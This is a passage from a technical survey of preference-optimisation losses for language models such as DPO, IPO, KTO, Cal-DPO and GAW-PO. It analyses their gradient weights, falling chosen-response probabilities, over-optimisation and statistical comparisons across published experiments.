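The rejected gradient is a sum over tokens, so the interference term in the equation for the chosen response is also a sum over tokens, $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle=\sum_t\langle g_w,g_t\rangle$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of one rejected token. A few tokens may account for most of the interference.

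Dutulescu and colleagues compute the weights once, before training. They attach a small adapter to the model and use its parameters to calculate the gradient of every rejected token. They compare each token's gradient with that of the paired chosen response and with the average over all chosen responses, and keep the larger inner product, $s_t$. The token's weight is then

$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

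A token that strongly supports the chosen response gets a low weight, and one that conflicts with it gets a high weight. The weights range from about 0.27 to 0.73, because the fraction inside the sigmoid is always between −1 and 1. The paper describes them as lying between 0 and 1, where 1 would be DPO's full push. Every rejected token, including the most harmful one, therefore gets a weaker push than under DPO, which makes GAW-PO partly a version of DPO-Shift with $f$ near 0.5.

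For example, a rejected response might have three tokens whose inner products with the chosen gradient are 3, 1 and −1. If we ignore the comparison with the dataset average, the tokens' weights are 0.27, 0.42 and 0.58, with a mean of 0.42.

| Weighting of rejected tokens | Interference with the chosen response |
|---|---|
| DPO | 3.0 |
| Equal weights of 0.42 | 1.3 |
| GAW-PO | 0.6 |

Equal weights reduce the interference by the same proportion as they reduce the push on the rejected response. GAW-PO halves the remaining interference by changing which tokens receive the push. This changes the direction of the rejected gradient as well as its weight, so no single weight ratio can describe the change.

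Equal weights are an important control because they are the same as DPO-Shift. Dutulescu and colleagues report that equal weights and random weights with the same mean both did worse than the gradient-based weights, so the weaker overall push doesn't account for the whole improvement.

The GAW-PO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, about 209,000 training pairs, 11 benchmarks and three seeds. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for TIS-DPO, the best of the other methods. It had the highest score on eight benchmarks, but two of these, BBH (+4.4 points) and the coding test LiveCodeBench (+3.4), accounted for most of its lead over DPO. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 29.76, below the model's 31.47 before preference training.

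The difference was much larger at low values of $\beta$. DPO performed best at about 0.02 and lost nearly all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.82. This fits the analysis in DPO-Shift. A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from the reference model, and DPO doesn't stop the probabilities of both responses from falling together. Any loss that puts less weight on the rejected response counteracts this fall, so equal token weights might provide some of the same stability.

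These results mainly concern output quality. A direct test of the gradient account would compare the chosen and rejected probabilities under DPO, equal weights and GAW-PO at the same $\beta$. Computing the GAW-PO weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although one set of weights can be used for many runs. Because the weights come from the starting model, they don't adjust as the gradients change during training.

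### Changing the gradients and keeping the ratio

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), by contrast, changes the optimiser and keeps the loss. Ordinary gradient descent uses the gradient at the model's current parameters. SAM first moves a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the starting point and takes its step with that gradient. This avoids regions where a small change in the parameters alters the loss sharply.

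The 2026 paper *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the fall in the probability of chosen responses to directions of high curvature. It applies SAM to DPO, which reduces the squeezing effect. The weight ratio for a pair stays at 1, because DPO's two weights are equal at every point, including the shifted point where SAM computes the gradient.

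The earlier example with four outputs shows how this can work. Training lowers the probability of D, the least likely output, by changing the logits directly. An ordinary step raises the logit of A, the most likely output, by 0.60, which is A's current probability. SAM first shifts the logits in the direction that makes D more likely. If that shift has length 1, it lowers A's probability to 0.47, so the actual step raises A's logit by only 0.47.

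| Output | Before | Ordinary step | Ordinary step, 13% smaller | SAM step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.676 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.214 | 0.230 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The smaller ordinary step lowers D by the same amount as SAM, which makes the comparison fair. SAM still moves less probability to A and takes less from B and C, so its benefit goes beyond that of a lower learning rate. We use a large movement, of length 1, to make the effect visible, and a shorter one would have a smaller effect.

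SAM improved results without changing the ratio of 1, so that ratio can't be the whole cause of the problem. This doesn't contradict the results from DPO-Shift and reward calibration. The harmful term in the equation for the chosen response is $d_l\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, the product of a weight and an inner product. DPO-Shift reduces the weight, filtering pairs by CHES score aims to reduce the inner product, and SAM alters the gradients that make up the step. Any of these changes can help, whatever made the product large.

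Testing SAM and reward calibration together would be more informative than testing either alone. If calibration changed the trajectories as much with SAM as without it, the two methods would probably be correcting different problems, such as squeezing in one case and interference between similar responses in the other. If calibration changed them much less with SAM, the two methods would more likely be correcting the same problem.

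## Whether a falling chosen probability means a worse model

Many papers treat a fall in the chosen response's probability as a fault in itself, and developers designed several of the losses above to prevent it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The chosen responses are good answers.
2. When they lose probability, worse answers gain it.
3. The answers that people sample from the model therefore get worse.

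Each step can fail, and a model can also get worse while its chosen responses keep their probability.

### How good the chosen responses are

Choosing a response shows only that the annotator preferred it to the other one in the pair. The chosen response may still be a poor answer that would lose most other comparisons. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of different ability, so some chosen responses may be worse than what the model being trained would write.

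*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) shows how much the value of imitation depends on the model. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems, which directly makes good answers more likely, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy on new problems from 31.2% to 54.4%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved only from 75.8% to 76.4%. It could already solve most of the problems, so it had less to gain from imitating the solutions.

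### How much probability moves

The responses that gain the lost probability are usually outside the dataset, but that doesn't make them worse. A typical dataset has only two responses to each prompt, so it leaves out nearly all the good ones.

A single long response also has very little probability to lose. If training reduced a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to zero, nobody sampling from the model would notice. People would notice a change in the many other responses with similar content, but the chosen response's log-probability measures that change only indirectly. It is sometimes a fair guide. Ren and Sutherland found that rephrasings of the chosen responses lost probability even faster than the originals during DPO.

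An average can also hide large differences between responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) plots the change in log-probability for each of the 92,900 chosen summaries in TL;DR's training set. After one pass of DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a significant portion of the summaries had become much less probable. The decreases were smaller with SquaredPO, a variant that uses a different penalty for diverging from the reference model.

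### From probabilities to sampled text

Even a large fall in log-probability may leave the output unchanged. Suppose the right token at each position of a 100-token response drops from a probability of 0.95 to 0.8. The response's log-probability falls by about 17, which makes the response 29 million times less likely. But greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would still produce the same text. So would top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.75, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.75. Plain sampling would be affected, because the chance of drawing a different token at each position would rise from 5% to 20%.

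The effect on users therefore depends on the decoding method and on whether another token becomes more probable than the right one. The total log-probability of the response doesn't show either of these.

### Why the average log-probability can be expected to fall

*From r to Q* offers a more basic objection, which is that some fall is a mathematical consequence of changing the model. Take responses sampled from the reference model and average their log-ratios, the changes in log-probability since the start of training:

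$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over reference samples can't be positive. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The average of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over these samples is the sum of $\pi_\theta$ over all responses, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The average log-ratio is zero only if the two models are identical.

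For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, from best to worst. Training moves some probability from C to A:

| Answer | Reference | Trained | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

The model has clearly improved, but the average log-ratio over reference samples is 0.5 × 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.69, or about −0.05.

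This result applies to samples from the reference model, whereas chosen responses have won a comparison. Suppose the reference model generates two answers independently and an annotator always prefers the better one. The chosen answer is then A 75% of the time, B 21% and C 4%. The average log-ratio is +0.11 for chosen answers and −0.20 for rejected ones. The mean of the two averages is again −0.05, because every sample is either chosen or rejected. For pairs like these, the argument implies only that the combined average must fall.

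*From r to Q* fills this gap by adding an assumption. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model's samples then follow the same distribution as the chosen responses, the average log-probability of the chosen responses has to fall when DPO changes the model's distribution. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* omits this condition when it calls the fall inevitable.

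A more general identity shows what happens without the assumption. If $q$ is the distribution of chosen responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The average rises when training brings the model closer to the distribution of chosen responses and falls when it moves the model further away. If the reference model already matches that distribution, the first term is zero and the average can only fall. If developers fine-tuned the reference model on other data, or not at all, the average can rise. This is consistent with the summarisation experiment in the same paper, where the chosen responses stayed above their reference probabilities when DPO started without SFT.

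The assumption also fails for the particular responses in a training set, because a model can memorise them. Their log-probabilities can then rise even if new responses from the same distribution would become less likely.

Even where the argument holds, it doesn't show that the fall is harmless, because the average falls whenever the model differs from the reference model, whether it has improved or broken. The KL divergence in the argument also runs in the opposite direction from the one that RLHF penalises, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose a model stops giving half of the reference model's answers, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest. The RLHF divergence is only log 2 (about 0.69), but the average log-probability of reference samples falls without limit. A model can therefore show a very large fall while staying close to the reference model by the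 measure that DPO's objective uses. *From r to Q* itself warns that lowering the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses" could cause overfitting.

### Likelihood over-optimisation

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how the chosen log-probability relates to the quality of a model's answers. They trained two Cohere models, Command R 7B and 35B, on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They tried DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC-HF, with six values of the main constant in each loss. To estimate each checkpoint's win probability, they used a reward model to compare its answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models.

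The best win probabilities often came with mid-range log-probabilities for both chosen and rejected responses, not with the highest chosen log-probability or the largest margin. On UltraFeedback, a curve with a single bend fitted the relation between chosen log-probability and win probability with 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, and checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so these percentages overstate the precision of the result. Under DPO and IPO, runs with very large margins lost win probability after about 1,000 steps.

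Another explanation is the amount of training. DPO lowered the chosen log-probability during training, so the checkpoints where it was high had often moved least from the starting model. A peak in the middle could mean that moderate training beats too little or too much. An experiment by Shi and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They combined DPO at three values of $\beta$ with an added SFT term at four strengths. When the term barely changed the chosen log-probability, the win probability barely changed either. When the term raised the chosen log-probability, the highest value still didn't reliably give the best answers.

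The best chosen log-probability also depends on the task. Scores on two factual question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, rose with the chosen log-probability. Models with a lower chosen log-probability wrote more varied text, which seemed to help on open-ended prompts up to a point.

Shi and colleagues propose two signs that the chosen probability has fallen too far, both based on the model's ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in these tokens' entropy, which measures how evenly they share their probability. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first as probability spread from the chosen response's tokens to plausible alternatives, then fell as other tokens came to dominate. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' total probability. This happened under the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising but the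 model more often produced tokens outside the top ten. A developer can monitor both measures during training and stop early. They are more useful than the chosen log-probability alone because they give some indication of where the lost probability is going.

Later experiments also found that raising the chosen probability can make answers worse. In Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift runs, the setting that gave the chosen responses the highest probability scored below DPO on both models. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO after a separate round of SFT, with and without ORPO's SFT term. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.4% with the term and 24.1% without it.

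ORPO can fail more severely than that. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench:

| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 6.31 | 2.12 |
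| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 7.28 | 5.41 |

These scores come without chosen log-probabilities, and a poor learning rate could explain the collapse on Llama. But a term that directly rewards the chosen response didn't prevent that collapse.

### A steady chosen probability and a worse model

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) provides a more direct test, because the chosen responses barely changed in probability. Yuan, an independent researcher, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on questions about company filings, using DPO with length-averaged log-probabilities and an SFT term. Over 180 steps, the chosen responses' average log-probability per token stayed within about 0.07 of its starting value, while that of the rejected responses fell by 14.2. This fall accounted for more than 96% of the growth in the margin between them.

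Yuan tested the model on three tasks, each with 160 items, and repeated the training with eight random seeds. The correct answers to these tasks were not among the chosen responses in training.

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in correct answer's log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a filing | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Writing a structured tool call | −3.52 | −1.04 |
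| Choosing one of five labels | −30 | −1.47 |

The model lost 30 points on the labelling task even though its chosen responses were as likely as before. Most training pairs trained it to prefer long analytical answers, whereas this task calls for only a label. The log-probability of the correct answers, unlike that of the chosen responses, fell most on the tasks where performance dropped most. A developer who cares about particular tasks would have had a better warning from tracking the log-probability of good answers to those tasks.

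The experiment had no run without the SFT term, so it doesn't show whether the term reduced the damage or added to it. Yuan also shows that a scoring rule can easily make accuracy seem to collapse. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task was 62% under strict matching, because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accuracy was 99% when the scorer accepted both forms.

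### Twenty losses on arithmetic problems

If the probability of the chosen response mattered a great deal for quality, losses that protect it should beat DPO in a controlled comparison. Li ran the largest such comparison, publishing it in March 2026. It covers DPO and 19 variants, each trained five times with different seeds on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K's test problems for some of the losses:

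| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
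| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about one false positive on average if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. By this standard, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about one percentage point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

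The study is too small to support that conclusion. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, or about one point. With five runs per loss and a significance threshold of 0.0026, the chance is about 2%. An 80% chance requires a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, which is over seven points at the spread seen for DPO. If ORPO's true advantage were the 2.5 standard deviations observed, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

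The absence of a significant difference is therefore not evidence that two losses are equally good. Yuan addressed this problem with an equivalence test, which counts two losses as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within five points of zero. In Li's figures, KTO's interval is about −1.9 to +3.3, so KTO and DPO are equivalent by this standard. ORPO's interval is about +1.9 to +6.3, so the data don't establish equivalence and suggest that ORPO was better on this task.

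The p-values are also uncertain. Li found that a bug in the training software made runs with different seeds process the data in the same order. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds. Identical runs should give identical accuracies under greedy decoding, but the table shows accuracies varying across seeds for every loss, and Li doesn't explain the discrepancy.

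SimPO's deficit may be due to tuning. Li set SimPO's $\beta$ to 0.1, but when Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best value for mathematics on larger Qwen 2.5 models, they settled on 20. SimPO's result also depended on scale. Of the five methods Li tested at 7 billion parameters, SimPO had the highest accuracy, at 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO.

The ranking weakly supports losses that resist a fall in the chosen response's probability. ORPO and CPO do this with an SFT term, DPOP and Cal-DPO do it with other terms, and all four averaged higher than DPO. In arithmetic, a chosen solution is usually correct, so there is good reason to keep it likely. But IPO also scored higher than DPO without any such term, and Li describes DPOP as "preference-weighted", which may mean that the code differs from DPO-Positive. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether these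 losses kept the chosen solutions more likely.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and, in most cases, several learning rates. They moved SFT into a separate stage for every method. They then compared four *pairwise* losses, which use the difference between the two responses' scores (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO), with four *pointwise* losses, which push each score towards its own goal (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). The version published at ICML 2026 covers several models and tasks. The table gives the average over the four losses in each group:

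| Model and task | Measure | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | Win rate against reference summaries | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 27.7 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | 29.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | 32.3 | 30.8 |

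On both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on AlpacaEval 2. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so complete separation on either model has a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest the test allows. The two groups were much closer on the 3-billion-parameter model and on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Some of the losses form matched pairs that differ only in how they combine the scores. ORPO and ASFT both use the odds of a response, meaning its length-averaged probability divided by one minus that probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO won 28.3% of comparisons and ASFT 20.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other losses, AlphaPO and a form of DPO with a different divergence. The pairwise version scored higher for both losses on both Qwen models, though by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on the smaller one.

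The explanation Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest is that a pointwise loss uses up some of the model's capacity on the average score for each prompt, leaving less for ranking difficult pairs. A pointwise loss generally puts unequal weights on the two scores, so it also pushes their average towards a particular level. A pairwise loss puts equal weights on them, which leaves the average free. The effect should be largest at intermediate difficulty, because a large model on an easy task has capacity to spare, and a small model on a hard task can't do much with either kind of loss.

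Tests of this idea used tiny networks that scored pairs of numbers. When a bias raised both scores for some prompts, networks with three hidden units ranked more pairs correctly if trained with pairwise losses, but this advantage disappeared in networks with more than four. Without the bias, all the losses performed equally well. The toy experiment supports the mechanism, but "intermediate difficulty" is hard to define in advance for a real model, and without an independent measure of difficulty, almost any pattern of gaps could fit the explanation.

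These results weaken the case for separable losses, which is that a loss such as DIL-BCE can keep pushing the chosen response's probability up after the rejected one's has fallen. Three of the four pointwise losses are separable. Cal-DPO isn't quite, because it contains a DPO term, but at the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B its separate terms contribute thousands of times more to the gradient than the DPO term does. The pointwise losses did worse than DPO, when they should have done better if controlling the common level of the two probabilities reliably improved answers.

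The conflict is limited to quality, since Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the losses by benchmark scores and KL divergence rather than by the paths of the chosen and rejected probabilities. The pointwise losses may have kept the chosen responses more likely and still produced worse answers, as happened in some of the DPO-Shift runs. The pointwise losses also differ in how they push on a chosen response that loses probability. As written in the paper, APO-Zero has the same form as the simple version of KTO, so its push weakens, while ASFT's does not. Recording both log-probabilities for a matched pair such as ORPO and ASFT would show whether the pointwise version controls them better, and how much quality is lost as a result.

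## Which classification predicts which failure

Losses that control the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses well do not reliably improve a model's answers. A classification can therefore predict one kind of failure well and be useless for another, so a fair comparison has to consider each failure separately.

### What counts as a prediction

A classification predicts failures if researchers can categorize a loss before training and correctly say from its category which failure will occur, even when that loss wasn't used to build the category. Liu et al.'s category for likelihood collapse doesn't meet this standard because it groups papers about a fall in likelihood that researchers had already seen. The chosen and rejected weights do better because researchers can derive them before training. But Yuan et al. and Chen et al. tested their theories mostly on the losses they had used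 to illustrate them, and Chen et al. located the disentanglement band using gradients from the same runs the band was meant to explain.

A forecast must also rule out some outcomes. The gradient condition allows DPO to lower the probabilities of both responses but does not require it, so we can't use the condition to predict whether this will happen without measuring the gradients.

To compare surveys with the gradient approach, we can treat each survey category as a prediction that a new loss will behave like the losses already in it, although most surveys don't claim to predict training failures.

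A search found no study that scores both kinds of category on the same runs. The closest is a comparison of eight losses by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which tests grouping them by whether they are pairwise or pointwise and by whether they use a reference model. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the four pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% with Llama 3.1 8B, and the four pointwise losses between 13.5% and 17.3%. Whether a loss used a reference model predicted its score poorly. Of the three losses without one, SimPO scored highest of all eight and ASFT lowest.

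Both schemes partly predict the first result. The survey puts DPO and IPO under pair-wise feedback, and Cal-DPO and NCA (noise contrastive alignment) under point-wise feedback. In the gradient approach, the same split roughly separates margin-based losses from separable ones. But the result concerns overall quality, so predicting a lower score does not identify the failure that caused it.

### Six losses under both schemes

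Cal-DPO's weights follow from the loss as Gorbatovski and colleagues write it, with a DPO term and two squared terms that pull the log-ratios towards $1/2\beta$ and $-1/2\beta$. Differentiating gives

$$d_w=\sigma(-\Delta)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}-2\Delta_w,\qquad d_l=\sigma(-\Delta)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}+2\Delta_l.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, both weights start at 10.5. If both log-probabilities then fall by 4, the chosen weight rises to 18.5 and the rejected weight drops to 2.5. Once the rejected log-probability has fallen by about 5, its weight turns negative and Cal-DPO starts to raise that log-probability again.

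The table compares the six losses after both log-probabilities fall by 4. The settings match the earlier examples, except that both responses have the same length.

| Loss | Survey category | Starting ratio | Ratio after the fall | Push on the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pair-wise feedback | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| IPO | Pair-wise feedback | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| SimPO | Reference-free; length bias | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
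| CPO | Offline; reference-free | 21 | 21 | Unchanged |
| KTO | Point-wise feedback | 1 | 1 | 93% weaker |
| Cal-DPO | Point-wise feedback | 1 | 7.4 | 76% stronger |

The survey puts KTO and Cal-DPO in the same group, although they respond in opposite ways when the chosen response's probability falls. This difference comes from the formulas and depends on using the version of KTO with a plain sigmoid. None of the studies above directly compares log-probabilities under the two losses.

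In Yuan and colleagues' summarisation runs on Mistral 7B, the probability of the chosen response fell under DPO and SimPO but rose under CPO. The weight ratio therefore groups these three losses better than the survey, which puts SimPO with CPO.

### Seven failures compared

The survey categories and the weights each help with different failures:

| Failure | Survey categories | Chosen and rejected weights |
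|---|---|---|
| Chosen probability falls | Group SimPO with CPO | Separate them, but DPO also needs gradients |
| Rejected probability rises | No category | A high ratio is a warning |
| Refusals lost | List safety methods | Help less than the similarity of the pairs |
| Outputs grow longer | Identify some losses that average over tokens | Identify these losses more fully |
| Wrong labels | List remedies | Size of the weights gives an untested forecast |
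| Over-optimisation | Group DPO with IPO | Ratio also groups them; the weights' sign separates them |
| Pairs left in the wrong order | Reference-free category is useful | Ratio gives no information |

The ratio most clearly predicted what happens to the chosen response for losses with an SFT term, but that term's effect is predictable without any theory of gradients. DPO-Shift and BDPO are stronger evidence for the ratio because they have no SFT term but still raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to DPO, as their ratios suggest.

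A high ratio also risks raising the probability of the rejected response, as CPO did on Pythia-2.8B. This risk applies mainly to short training runs, since the rejected response's probability still fell in *Rethinking DPO*'s 100-pass run with an SFT term.

DPO reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments, but neither scheme would have predicted this from the loss function alone, because the outcome depended on how many pairs contained two refusals. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop, which gives the ratio some support, but selecting dissimilar pairs raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. The survey's safety category contains methods designed to reduce harmful output, so it doesn't predict what happens when an ordinary loss is trained on refusals.

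### Longer answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, report the average length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2 after training with different losses. These are the changes from the starting model:

| Loss | Change in length | Averages log-probability over tokens? | In the survey's length category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | −8.2% | Yes | Yes |
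| RRHF | −7.2% | Yes | Yes |
| ORPO | −4.9% | Yes | No |
| DPO | −3.9% | No | No |
| R-DPO | −3.9% | No | Yes |
| KTO | −2.4% | No | No |
| IPO | +1.1% | No | No |
| SLiC-HF | +1.3% | No | No |
| CPO | +10.0% | No | No |

The three losses that average over tokens shortened answers the most. Averaging divides the weights by response length, so ORPO can be identified from the formula, although the survey leaves it out of its length category. The survey includes R-DPO in that category because it adds a length penalty, but its answers were as long as DPO's. R-DPO and DPO both have a weight ratio of 1.

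This pattern comes from only one model and one set of pairs, and we noticed it after seeing the results. DPO shortened answers here, but it had lengthened them in other experiments, which led Liu and colleagues to develop LD-DPO. They also found that DPO's sensitivity to length was lower in more capable models.

A second study supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the length of an answer explained much more of its DPO implicit reward in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions. A forecast about length therefore needs to include the model as well as the loss.

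### Wrong labels

Wrong labels may be common. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to score both responses in five open preference datasets. In four of them, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be errors by the reward model or pairs of nearly equal quality, so the figure does not mean that 20–30% of labels are wrong. Djuhera and colleagues trained only with DPO, so their results cannot show whether another loss would handle wrong labels better.

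The noisy-data category in Liu and colleagues' survey lists methods for handling noise but does not rank the standard losses by their sensitivity to it. The weights suggest a ranking. Suppose a pair has the wrong label, and training on other, correct pairs has lowered the log-probability of its "chosen" response by 10 and raised that of its "rejected" response by 10. The table shows how the push towards the wrong answer changes when both responses are 100 tokens long and the other settings are as before.

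| Loss | Chosen weight at the start | Chosen weight after the change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 10 | 50 | 5 times |
| Cal-DPO | 10.5 | 31 | 3 times |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.088 | 1.8 times |
| SimPO | 0.0146 | 0.0160 | 1.1 times |
| CPO | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.04 times |
| KTO | 0.25 | 0.00005 | Almost vanishes |

Wrong labels that the rest of the data contradicts should harm IPO and Cal-DPO most and have little effect on KTO. KTO would also ignore a correctly labelled pair that is difficult for the model. CPO's weight on a mislabelled pair hardly grows, but its SFT term keeps training the model to imitate the wrong answer.

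If the model can memorise the wrong labels, the order may change. IPO stops widening the margin once it reaches its target, while DPO keeps going. This fits Yang and colleagues' description of IPO as a loss meant to be robust to noise. For the four losses with a reference model, the weight ratio is 1 before and after the change, so these forecasts depend only on the size of the weights.

Losses also differ in how they handle contradictory labels. Rafailov and colleagues describe a prompt with three possible responses, where the first is preferred to the second in one labelled pair and the order is reversed in another. DPO's loss is lowest when the model treats the first two responses equally. The model can do this either by splitting all the probability between them or by moving it all to the third response, which appears in neither pair. Cal-DPO's squared terms prevent the shift to the third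 response by holding the first two near their reference probabilities. Separability, or something close to it, therefore predicts which losses keep probability on the labelled responses when labels conflict.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves what the loss measures but makes the answers worse. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF without its SFT term on Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with seven values of $\beta$ for each loss, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

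With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved further from the reference model. At low values of $\beta$, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. DPO and SLiC behaved much like each other.

Neither the survey categories nor the weight ratio separates IPO from DPO, since both losses use pair-wise feedback and have a ratio of 1. The weights themselves do differ. These are their values with $\beta=0.1$, using the versions of the losses in that study:

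| Loss | Relative margin 0 | Relative margin 5 | Relative margin 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| SLiC without SFT term | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| IPO | 0.200 | 0.100 | −0.100 |

Beyond a margin of 10, DPO keeps pushing the chosen and rejected responses apart, SLiC stops, and IPO pushes them back together. IPO's negative weight could explain why it resisted over-optimisation better than the other two, but this explanation was proposed after the result was known. It also leaves out model size, which mattered a great deal. The smallest model showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately under every loss.

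Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the fall in the chosen response's log-probability and found a similar hump. Even if a classification predicted this fall perfectly, we still could not tell from it whether training had passed the peak.

### Pairs left in the wrong order

DPO measures improvement over the reference model, so its loss can be low while the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model's plain margin for a pair is −30 and training raises it to −10. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one.

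Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal RLHF solution can have the same problem. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the true scores of the two responses, the ideal model's margin is

$$m^*=m_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r_w-r_l}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a score difference of 2 adds 20 to the reference margin, again raising it from −30 to −10. The margin stays negative because the penalty for leaving the reference model outweighs the preference.

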